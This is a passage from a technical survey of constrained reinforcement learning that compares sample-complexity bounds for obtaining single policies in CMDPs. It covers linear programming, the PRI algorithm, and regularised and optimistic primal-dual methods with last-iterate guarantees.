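| Discounted, tabular | $\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2}$ | $\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^5\varepsilon^2\zeta^2}$ | $\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^5\varepsilon^2\zeta^2}$ |
| Discounted, linear | $\frac{d^2}{(1-\gamma)^4\varepsilon^2}$ | $\frac{d^2}{(1-\gamma)^6\varepsilon^2\zeta^2}$ | $\frac{d^2}{(1-\gamma)^5\varepsilon^2\zeta^2}$ |
| Average reward | $\frac{SA(B+L)}{\varepsilon^2}$ | $\frac{SA(B+L)}{\varepsilon^2\zeta^2}$ | $\frac{SA(B+L)}{\varepsilon^2\zeta^2}$ |

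The published version of that paper, Liu, Yang and Vaswani (2026), includes the lower bound for linear problems. In the average-reward setting, the part of the lower bound that involves L applies only to algorithms that sample every state-action pair equally often. Average reward lies between 0 and 1, so tightening the budget by Δ loses at most Δ/ζ, and strict feasibility adds no power of the horizon in this setting.

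A mixture is least satisfactory for average reward. Wei and colleagues' method outputs a list of deterministic policies. The user draws one and follows it forever, so a bad draw is permanent. However, *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives* (2025) notes that a single stationary policy, even a stochastic one, cannot always replace the mixture. Suppose a learner can stay in a state with reward 1 and cost 1 per step, or leave permanently for a state with neither, and the budget is 0.5 per step. A stationary policy that leaves with any positive probability eventually leaves, so its average reward is 0. One that never leaves has an average cost of 1, which exceeds the budget. Only a mixture of the two reaches an average reward of 0.5 within the budget.

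### Solving a linear program for one policy

In episodic problems, a learner can get a single policy by estimating the transition probabilities well enough and then solving the linear program. Suppose its model gives the expected reward and cost of every policy to within ε/2. The learner solves the program for this model with budget b + ε/2. The best feasible policy $\pi^\star$ remains allowed, because its estimated cost is at most b + ε/2. If $\hat\pi$ is the solution and $\hat V$ denotes values in the model, then

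$$V_r^{\hat\pi} \ge \hat V_r^{\hat\pi} - \frac{\varepsilon}{2} \ge \hat V_r^{\pi^\star} - \frac{\varepsilon}{2} \ge V^\star - \varepsilon, \qquad V_c^{\hat\pi} \le \hat V_c^{\hat\pi} + \frac{\varepsilon}{2} \le b + \varepsilon.$$

Both guarantees hold for the same stochastic policy, so one policy's errors cannot offset another's. The policy still randomises, but afresh in every episode, so its average cost over many episodes stays close to its expected cost.

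Reward-free exploration provides such a model. With RF-Express, it takes about $S^2AH^3/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, S times as many as Liu, Li and Yang's algorithm takes to produce its mixture. For S = 10, A = 4, H = 10 and ε = 1, that is 400,000 episodes instead of 40,000. For strict feasibility, the learner can tighten the budget and estimate all values to within about ζε/(4H). This takes about $S^2AH^5/(\varepsilon^2\zeta^2)$ episodes, or 40 million at ζ = 1, which is again S times as many as for a mixture.

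HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues follow this route with a simulator, for transitions that are the same at every step. They keep the original budget, which creates a difficulty, because the estimated CMDP may have no feasible policy even if the true one does. Their extended linear program therefore chooses a policy and a plausible set of transition probabilities together. It returns a single policy that satisfies relaxed feasibility after

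$$\frac{256\,S^2AH^3}{\varepsilon^2}\log\frac{12(m+2)SAH}{\delta}$$

transitions, where m is the number of constraints. At ε = 0.2 and δ = 0.05, the example with one constraint needs about 32 billion transitions. Having ten constraints instead of one adds only 11%.

The factor S² arises because the proof requires accurate value estimates for all policies at once. The Bellman equations identify the optimal policy in an unconstrained MDP, which allows a narrower argument, but they do not identify it in a CMDP.

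Their online version solves the extended program before every episode. All but about $S^2AH^2/\varepsilon^2$ of its policies, up to logarithmic factors, are within ε on both reward and cost. The bound doesn't identify these good policies, but they make up at least half of a run twice as long as the bound, so testing a few random candidates works again. In simulations on grids with 9 and 25 states, both versions reached the optimal value, and the online version did better with fewer samples.

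The policy produced by linear programming takes little memory to store. In the running example, it consists of 400 action probabilities. The ordinary linear program has 400 variables, and the extended one has 4,000 because it also includes the next state. With RF-Express, the learner solves the program only once, after exploration. But reward-free exploration ignores costs, so it doesn't limit constraint violations during training.

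Miryoosefi and Jin (2021), in *A Simple Reward-free Approach to Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, also begin with reward-free exploration, but then adjust weights on the reward and constraint signals instead of solving a linear program. In each round, the learner computes a policy for the current weights, plays it for one episode and updates the weights. After about H²/ε² rounds, up to logarithmic factors, it returns the uniform mixture of these policies. The model only needs to be accurate for weighted combinations of the m constraint signals, so exploration takes about $\min\{m,S\}\,SAH^4/\varepsilon^2$ episodes. With one constraint, 1,000 states and ten steps, this is a hundredth of the $S^2AH^3/\varepsilon^2$ episodes needed for the linear program, but the output is a mixture in which the errors of individual policies may cancel.

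The linear program also becomes impractical when there are many states. With a million states, four actions and ten steps, it has 40 million variables, and with infinitely many states it has infinitely many. Miryoosefi and Jin's method extends to linear MDPs, where it needs about $d^3H^6/\varepsilon^2$ episodes for $d$ features, regardless of the number of states, and still outputs a mixture.

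## Obtaining a single policy in constrained MDPs

Solving a linear program gives a single policy, but the learner first needs a model that is accurate for every policy. Primal-dual methods avoid the linear program, but their guarantees usually cover only a mixture of policies, each of which may be bad on its own. To get one good policy from these methods, a learner can either work out where the optimal policy has to randomise and then estimate the probabilities, or change the primal-dual updates so that the policies stop oscillating.

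### Few decisions need randomness

The first approach comes from *Model-Free, Regret-Optimal Best Policy Identification in Online CMDPs* (Zhou, Wei and Ying, 2024). It relies on a late-1980s result by Koole and Ross that some optimal policy in a CMDP with N constraints randomises in at most N combinations of state and step.

The proof counts the positive variables in the linear program over occupancy probabilities. This program has an optimal solution at a corner of the feasible set, where at least as many constraints hold with equality as there are variables. Suppose this solution reaches R combinations of state and step, which have RA variables between them. The R flow equations and N cost constraints account for at most R + N of the equalities. The remaining equalities, at least RA − R − N of them, are nonnegativity constraints, so at least that many variables are zero and at most R +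 N are positive. Each reached combination has at least one positive variable, and those where the policy randomises have at least two, so the policy randomises in at most N combinations.

With S = 10 states, A = 4 actions, horizon H = 10 and a single start state, a policy can reach at most 91 state-step pairs. Under one constraint, some optimal policy is deterministic in at least 90 of those 91 pairs.

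Such a policy is equivalent to a small mixture of deterministic policies. An episode visits each combination of state and step at most once, so the learner can make all the random choices before the episode starts. Each set of choices is a deterministic policy, and there are at most $2^N$ of them. On the machine with a repair budget of 0.6, the optimal policy is equivalent to a mixture with weight 0.6 on repairing only at step 1 and weight 0.4 on never repairing. The learner therefore has to find a few deterministic policies and their weights.

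### Pruning, refinement and identification

Zhou and colleagues' algorithm, PRI, does this in three phases. It is model-free, meaning it never estimates transition probabilities. To allow for estimation errors, it tightens every constraint by $\log^2 K/\sqrt K$, where $K$ sets the length of the run.

1. **Pruning** removes actions that an optimal policy can do without. PRI repeatedly runs Triple-Q, a version of Q-learning for constrained problems, for $K^{1/4}$ episodes at a time and drops actions that Triple-Q rarely uses. It then runs Triple-Q with and without each remaining action. If the average rewards differ by at most $4/K^{0.03}$ and the constraints still hold, it drops the action. Otherwise it tests whether that action alone is enough in that state. Majority votes over about 4 log K comparisons make errors less likely.
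2. **Refinement** finds the weights. PRI plays the remaining deterministic policies for $\sqrt K$ rounds of $\sqrt K$ episodes, dividing each round according to the current weights. After each round it updates its estimates of their rewards and costs, then solves a linear program with one variable per policy to get new weights.
3. **Identification** turns the mixture into one policy. PRI plays the mixture for another K episodes, counts how often it takes each action in each state and step, and uses these frequencies as the output policy's action probabilities.

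Pruning takes at most $20H^2SAK^{1/4}\log K$ episodes according to the main theorem, although the proof gives a count smaller by a factor of H. The other two phases take K episodes each.

The learner uses the frequencies in the last phase in place of a mixture of policies, as it could after an ordinary low-regret run. This substitution works better here because the policies in the mixture differ in at most N places. Everywhere else, the learner has already identified one action that has probability 1.

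### What PRI guarantees

For sufficiently large K, PRI's regret is at most of order $H\sqrt K$, up to logarithmic factors, and its total signed violation is zero. The best earlier regret bound for a model-free method grew as $K^{4/5}$. With probability $1 - \tilde O(1/\sqrt K)$, where the tilde hides logarithmic factors, the output policy has a shortfall of order $1/\sqrt K$ and meets every constraint exactly.

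The failure probability shrinks only as $1/\sqrt K$, so a failure probability of δ requires K of order $1/\delta^2$. Lowering δ from 0.05 to 0.001 then multiplies K by 2,500, whereas it would multiply K by only 2.3 if K scaled with log(1/δ). A shortfall of ε separately requires K of order $1/\varepsilon^2$. The run length K depends on the larger of these two numbers, whereas for a policy drawn at random from a low-regret run it depends on their product.

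This dependence on δ is probably avoidable. The analysis uses confidence intervals that fail with a probability tied to K, and a learner that knew δ could set the intervals from δ instead. A user can also run PRI about log(1/δ) times at a moderate K, then test the reward and cost of each output policy on new episodes. This works because most runs produce a policy with both good reward and good cost.

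The theorem also assumes that the CMDP is well separated. Suppose some actions are forbidden so that no optimal policy remains, and take the larger of the reward shortfall and the excess cost for each remaining policy. Let $\sigma_{\min}$ be the smallest such value over all remaining policies and all such restrictions. The CMDP is well separated if $\sigma_{\min}$ is positive and does not depend on K. In the earlier two-action problem, where A has reward and cost 1, B has reward and cost 0, and the budget is 0.5, $\sigma_{\min}$ is 0.5.

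Every fixed CMDP has a positive $\sigma_{\min}$, because there are only finitely many ways to forbid actions. The restrictive requirement is that K be large compared with $1/\sigma_{\min}$. At K = 100 million, the pruning tolerance $4/K^{0.03}$ is 2.3, which is more than any possible difference in reward in the two-action problem. Since B alone meets the budget, PRI would therefore discard A and return a policy with a shortfall of 0.5. The tolerance falls below 1 only when K exceeds about $10^{20}$, and the proof requires K to be at least about $10^{40}$. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the leading term of their regret bound is free of S and A only because the required size of K depends on them.

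### Finding the right proportions

In an unconstrained problem with clear gaps, regret can grow as slowly as log K, because the learner only has to find the right actions. But Zhou and colleagues prove that for any learner in the constrained setting, there is a well-separated CMDP on which either the regret or the violation is at least of order $H\sqrt K$.

In their example, the learner makes one choice at the first step. Action u gives a reward of 1 at every later step. Action v gives no reward but earns a safety score of 1 per step with probability p and 0.5 per step otherwise. The expected total safety score must be at least (H − 1)/3, so the best policy chooses v with probability 2/(3(1 + p)), or about 0.444 when p = 0.5. Both actions are clearly necessary, and $\sigma_{\min}$ is at least (H − 1)/3. But the learner cannot reliably distinguish p = 0.5 from $p = 0.5 + 1/\sqrt K$ in K episodes,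 and the best probabilities of choosing v in these two cases differ by order $1/\sqrt K$. Using the wrong probability loses reward or safety of order $H/\sqrt K$ in each episode.

The same example shows why exact identification does not carry over from unconstrained to constrained problems. With ε = 0, the learner would have to output 2/(3(1 + p)) exactly, and no finite amount of data determines p exactly. For positive ε, the learner must estimate p to within about ε/H, which takes on the order of $H^2/\varepsilon^2$ episodes however large $\sigma_{\min}$ is.

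Zhou and colleagues tested PRI with much longer comparisons than the theory prescribes. On a random CMDP with three states, three actions and three steps, the output policy had a reward of 1.561, compared with the optimum of 1.573. Its constrained total was 2.016, above the required minimum of 2. After eight million episodes, PRI's regret was about 69,000, compared with 1.57 million for Triple-Q.

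The second test was a five-by-five grid with obstacles and a limit of 0.5 on the average cost of hitting them. The output policy had a cost of 0.499 and randomised once. Each comparison in the pruning phase used 200,000 episodes, whereas $K^{1/4}$ is only 47 for the test's $K$ of five million. The experiments show that the three phases can work together, but they do not use the theorem's settings.

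### Damping the oscillation

The second approach keeps the primal-dual method but makes the policies converge. In the two-action problem, the correct Lagrange multiplier alone does not determine how often the learner should play each action.

Small updates do not solve this. Suppose each round changes the log-odds of A by η times A's current advantage and the Lagrange multiplier by η times the excess cost. Halving the log-odds puts them on the same scale as the multiplier. In these units, each round close to the solution multiplies the squared distance from it by $1 + \eta^2/4$, so the policy and the multiplier spiral slowly away from the solution.

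Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs*, add two terms to the Lagrangian. For an episodic problem with one cost it becomes

$$L_\tau(\pi,\lambda) = V_r^\pi - \lambda(V_c^\pi - b) + \tau\left(\mathcal H(\pi) + \frac{\lambda^2}{2}\right).$$

The entropy $\mathcal H(\pi)$ is the expected total, over the steps of an episode, of $\log(1/p)$, where p is the probability that the policy gave to the action it took. It is larger for more random policies. The learner maximises $L_\tau$ over policies and minimises it over prices, so the entropy term discourages extreme policies and the quadratic term discourages high prices. With both terms, there is exactly one solution. Each round makes one small update to both:

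$$\pi_{k+1,h}(a \mid s) \propto \pi_{k,h}(a \mid s)\, e^{\eta Q_{k,h}(s,a)}, \qquad \lambda_{k+1} = (1-\eta\tau)\lambda_k + \eta\,(V_c^{\pi_k} - b).$$

Here $Q_k$ is the action value for the reward minus the cost times the Lagrange multiplier, plus the entropy term. The learner keeps the multiplier between zero and a fixed maximum.

In the two-action problem, the squared distance is now multiplied by about $(1-\eta\tau)^2 + \eta^2/4$ each round. The distance shrinks when this factor is below 1, which holds when η is less than about 8τ. With η = τ = 0.1, the distance shrinks by about 0.9% per round, so reducing it a hundredfold takes roughly 525 rounds.

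The regularised solution is slightly wrong, however. At τ = 0.1 it plays A with probability 0.596 instead of 0.5 and exceeds the budget by 0.096. At τ = 0.01 the excess is about 0.01. Reducing τ shrinks this bias but also slows convergence.

### The contraction argument

Proofs of convergence follow one number, which combines the distance of the policy and the distance of the price from the regularised solution $(\pi_\tau^\star, \lambda_\tau^\star)$. For an episodic problem it is

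$$\Phi_k = \sum_{h,s} d_h^{\pi_\tau^\star}(s)\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi_{\tau,h}^\star(\cdot \mid s),\, \pi_{k,h}(\cdot \mid s)\right) + \frac12(\lambda_k - \lambda_\tau^\star)^2,$$

where $d_h^{\pi_\tau^\star}(s)$ is the probability that the regularised solution reaches s at step h. If the learner knows the values of its policies exactly, each round satisfies

$$\Phi_{k+1} \le (1-\eta\tau)\Phi_k + C\eta^2.$$

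The first term reflects the contraction towards the solution, and the second bounds the overshoot from a finite step size. Applying the inequality repeatedly gives $\Phi_{k+1} \le e^{-\eta\tau k}\Phi_1 + C\eta/\tau$, so the effect of the initial distance becomes negligible after about $1/(\eta\tau)$ rounds, up to a logarithmic factor.

When Φ is small, the policy's reward and cost are close to those of the regularised solution. Each differs by at most $H^{3/2}\sqrt{2\Phi_k}$, by Pinsker's inequality, which bounds the difference between two distributions by the square root of their divergence. An accuracy of ε therefore requires both Φ and η/τ to be of order ε².

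Ding and colleagues choose τ of order ε² and η of order ε⁴, which gives about $\varepsilon^{-6}$ rounds. Their theorem applies to discounted problems and bounds the number of updates with exact values, not the number of episodes. In their experiment, the regularised method's early oscillations died out and its final policy met the constraint, while the final policy of an unregularised primal-dual method violated it.

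They also propose the optimistic gradient method, which uses no regularisation. Each round takes a trial step using the previous gradient, then computes the gradient at the trial point and uses it for the real step. This corrects for the rotation. The "optimism" here is unrelated to upper confidence bounds. In the two-action problem with η = 0.1, the distance shrinks by only about 0.25% per round, but the policy converges to the unregularised solution.

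Convergence then takes on the order of $\log^2(1/\varepsilon)$ rounds, with a problem-dependent constant that may be very large. The theorem requires all optimal policies to have the same state-visitation distribution. It also requires every state to have a positive probability of being the start state, which excludes problems with a single fixed start.

ReLOAD (Moskovitz et al., 2023) also uses optimistic updates and worked well in experiments. According to Müller et al., its convergence proof covers only an idealised version whose updates cannot be computed efficiently.

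### Learning while the model is unknown

Müller and colleagues extended the regularised method to several constraints and to a learner that plays real episodes. After each episode, the learner re-estimates the rewards, costs and transition probabilities, adds bonuses that make all these estimates optimistic, and performs one update. The entropy term also needs a bonus because future entropy depends on the unknown transitions. Each update requires evaluating a single policy on each signal, which takes less computation than solving a linear program.

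Their main theorem shows that strong regret and strong violation, which count only positive shortfalls and excess costs, are at most of order $K^{13/14}$ over $K$ episodes. This was the first such bound for a polynomial-time primal-dual algorithm. It implies that the share of episodes more than ε over budget is at most about $K^{-1/14}/\varepsilon$. Halving this bound takes 16,384 times as many episodes. At ε = 0.1, guaranteeing a share of at most 10% takes about $10^{28}$ episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms.

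The proof also gives an error bound of order $K^{-1/14}$ for the final policy, so about $\varepsilon^{-14}$ episodes are enough for accuracy ε. *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs* reduces this to $\varepsilon^{-6}$ with a sharper analysis of essentially the same dynamics. Its main change concerns the maximum Lagrange multiplier $\lambda_{\max}$.

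Müller and colleagues' bound on the violation contains both $\tau\lambda_{\max}$ and $1/\lambda_{\max}$. To make both of order ε, they let $\lambda_{\max}$ grow as 1/ε and set τ to order ε². In the newer analysis, the regularised multiplier $\lambda_\tau^\star$ is provably bounded by a constant that does not depend on ε. The regularised policy exceeds the budget by exactly $\tau\lambda_\tau^\star$, as in the two-action problem, so τ can be of order ε.

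The rate follows from the contraction argument. Over K episodes, the estimation errors sum to about $\lambda_{\max}^2\sqrt K$ and add η times this amount to Φ. The initial distance disappears by the end of the run if η is about 1/(τK), up to logarithms. The requirement that Φ be of order ε² becomes

$$\frac{\lambda_{\max}^2}{\tau\sqrt K} \lesssim \varepsilon^2, \qquad \text{so} \qquad K \gtrsim \frac{\lambda_{\max}^4}{\tau^2\varepsilon^4}.$$

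This is $\varepsilon^{-6}$ with a fixed $\lambda_{\max}$ and τ of order ε, and $\varepsilon^{-12}$ with $\lambda_{\max}$ of order 1/ε and τ of order ε². Less conservative choices of τ and η account for the rest of the improvement over $\varepsilon^{-14}$.

The other factors are large as well. For tabular problems with one constraint, the full bound is $(SA)^3H^{16}/(\zeta^6\varepsilon^6)$ up to logarithmic factors, where ζ is the Slater constant. With S = 10, A = 4, H = 10, ζ = 1 and ε close to 1, this gives about $6 \times 10^{20}$ episodes. Unlike PRI's bound, the bound depends on δ only through logarithms.

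### Uniform-PAC and shrinking safety margins

Kitamura and others proved in 2024 that a regularised primal-dual algorithm can be uniform-PAC for CMDPs. The number of episodes in which the policy is more than ε from optimal or more than ε over budget is at most about $\varepsilon^{-7}$, for all ε at once. As in the unconstrained case, integrating this count over ε bounds the regret, here giving strong regret and violation of order $K^{6/7}$, but a learner cannot tell from the count when its latest policy is safe to install. It can instead draw several policies from a long run and test them.

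Zuo, Wang and He (2026), in *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs*, add a safety margin that shrinks over time. In episode t, their algorithm FlexDOME tightens each constraint by a margin $m_t$ of order $t^{-1/6}$. It uses a step size of $t^{-5/6}$ and regularisation $\tau_t = t^{-1/6}$. Once the margin is small enough for the tightened problem to have a solution, the policy in episode t satisfies

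$$\text{shortfall} \le H^{3/2}\sqrt{2\Phi_t} + \tau_t H\log A + \frac{H}{\zeta}m_t, \qquad \text{excess cost} \le H^{3/2}\sqrt{2\Phi_t} + \frac{4H}{\zeta}\tau_t - m_t.$$

A larger margin reduces both the reward and the excess cost. The estimation error in $\sqrt{\Phi_t}$ shrinks about as fast as $t^{-1/6}$, so a margin of the same order with a large enough constant eventually exceeds all the error terms, and from then on the policies stay within budget. The margin must cover the errors in each episode separately, because in a strong sum a large margin in one episode cannot offset an error in another.

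The strong violation of FlexDOME is therefore bounded by a constant, up to logarithmic factors, while its strong regret grows as $K^{5/6}$. But the constant may be very large. With S = 10, A = 4, H = 10, one constraint, ζ = 5 and δ = 0.05, the prescribed margin stays above half of ζ for about $10^{29}$ episodes, and until then the proof bounds the violation in each episode only by H.

In their experiments, Zuo and colleagues multiplied the margin by $10^{-5}$ because the theoretical value was too conservative. With this smaller margin, FlexDOME kept violations close to zero on random problems with 20 states, five actions and five steps. With a fixed constraint threshold, its regret was slightly higher than that of the algorithm by Kitamura and others. Without regularisation, the oscillations returned.

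The per-episode bound shrinks as $t^{-1/6}$, so reaching an ε-optimal policy takes about $\varepsilon^{-6}$ episodes. Zuo and colleagues also state a separate last-iterate theorem with $\varepsilon^{-4}$ updates and no constraint violation. Its proof assumes that the learner knows the transition probabilities, so the number of updates can't be compared with the number of episodes in online learning.

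### Last-iterate guarantees with many states

When there are very many states, a last-iterate guarantee also means the user doesn't have to store a large mixture of policies or solve a huge linear program. *Last-Iterate Guarantees* covers linear MDPs whose costs are also linear in the features.

The learner estimates action values by ridge regression with an elliptical bonus, as LSVI-UCB does. Storing the policy is harder. Each update multiplies the action probabilities by $e^{\eta Q_k}$, so the exact policy depends on every past value estimate. The algorithm instead stores one weight vector $\omega_h$ per step and uses the policy

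$$\pi_h(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\varphi(s,a)^\top\omega_h}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\varphi(s,a')^\top\omega_h}},$$

where φ is a vector of policy features. After each round it adjusts $\omega_h$ to match the exact update as closely as possible. It only needs to match differences between actions, since adding the same amount to every action's score in a state leaves the policy unchanged.

If the learner reuses all its past data, about $\varepsilon^{-6}$ episodes are enough, with factors that depend on the number of features instead of the number of states. If it collects a new batch for every update, it needs about $\varepsilon^{-4}$ updates with $\varepsilon^{-6}$ episodes each, or $\varepsilon^{-10}$ in total. The same framework covers more general classes of value functions, provided the class contains the result of every Bellman update. The bound then depends on the complexity of the class instead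 of the number of features.

These rates assume that the compressed policy follows the exact updates very closely. An error of $\epsilon_{\mathrm{act}}$ per update, relative to the step size, can increase the final error by up to about $H^{5/3}(\epsilon_{\mathrm{act}}/\zeta)^{1/3}$. For H = 10, ζ = 1 and a final error of 0.1, $\epsilon_{\mathrm{act}}$ must be about $10^{-8}$. The paper's experiment ran 15,000 updates on a small synthetic problem. Regularisation substantially reduced the oscillation, but the experiment does not test the rate.

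### Final policies and strong sums

A bound on strong regret and violation does not guarantee a good final policy, and a good final policy can follow frequent violations during training. In the two-action problem, a learner that plays A only in square-numbered episodes and the optimal policy otherwise has a strong violation of about $0.5\sqrt K$, yet its latest policy may exceed the budget by 0.5. A bound that covers every late policy, as FlexDOME's does, limits both the final policy's error and the strong regret and violation.

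The table shows how the number of episodes depends on ε in tabular problems. It omits all other factors, so the last column compares only the powers of ε.

| Result | What the bound covers | Episodes | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and colleagues | Final policy, strong sums | $\varepsilon^{-14}$ | $10^{14}$ |
| Kitamura and others | Number of bad episodes | $\varepsilon^{-7}$ | $10^7$ |
| Zuo and colleagues | Late policies, strong sums | $\varepsilon^{-6}$ | $10^6$ |
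| *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs*, reusing data | Final policy | $\varepsilon^{-6}$ | $10^6$ |
| Reward-free exploration and a linear program | Single output policy | $\varepsilon^{-2}$ | 100 |
| Liu, Li and Yang's primal-dual method | Mixture | $\varepsilon^{-2}$ | 100 |

For tabular problems, the linear program already produces a single policy at the $\varepsilon^{-2}$ rate, so requiring a single policy does not explain the slower $\varepsilon^{-6}$ rate.

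Strong sums of order $\sqrt K$, such as those of Efroni and colleagues' linear-programming algorithms, give the same rate if the learner draws and tests a few policies from the run. *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2023) obtained such bounds for a Lagrangian method that requires a known policy strictly within budget. Zuo and colleagues list two more recent algorithms with $\sqrt K$ bounds and no such requirement. None of these results guarantees that the last policy is good.

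The slower rates therefore come from regularised primal-dual methods or from their analysis. The analysis was clearly responsible for part of the slowdown, since a better proof reduced $\varepsilon^{-14}$ to $\varepsilon^{-6}$ without a fundamentally different method. Müller and colleagues found in simulations that hand-chosen settings worked much better than the theory predicts. Two steps in the current proofs still worsen the rate. The learner must reduce Φ to order ε² to get an error of ε, and a small τ makes the pull towards the solution weak, so estimation errors accumulate.

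It is not known whether these losses are unavoidable for this family of methods. Zuo and colleagues argue that their schedules give the best trade-off within their framework, and that adjusting them cannot achieve a regret of $\sqrt K$. Their argument does not rule out an improvement from a different analysis or a different way of stabilising the updates. The known lower bound for any method is of order $\varepsilon^{-2}$.
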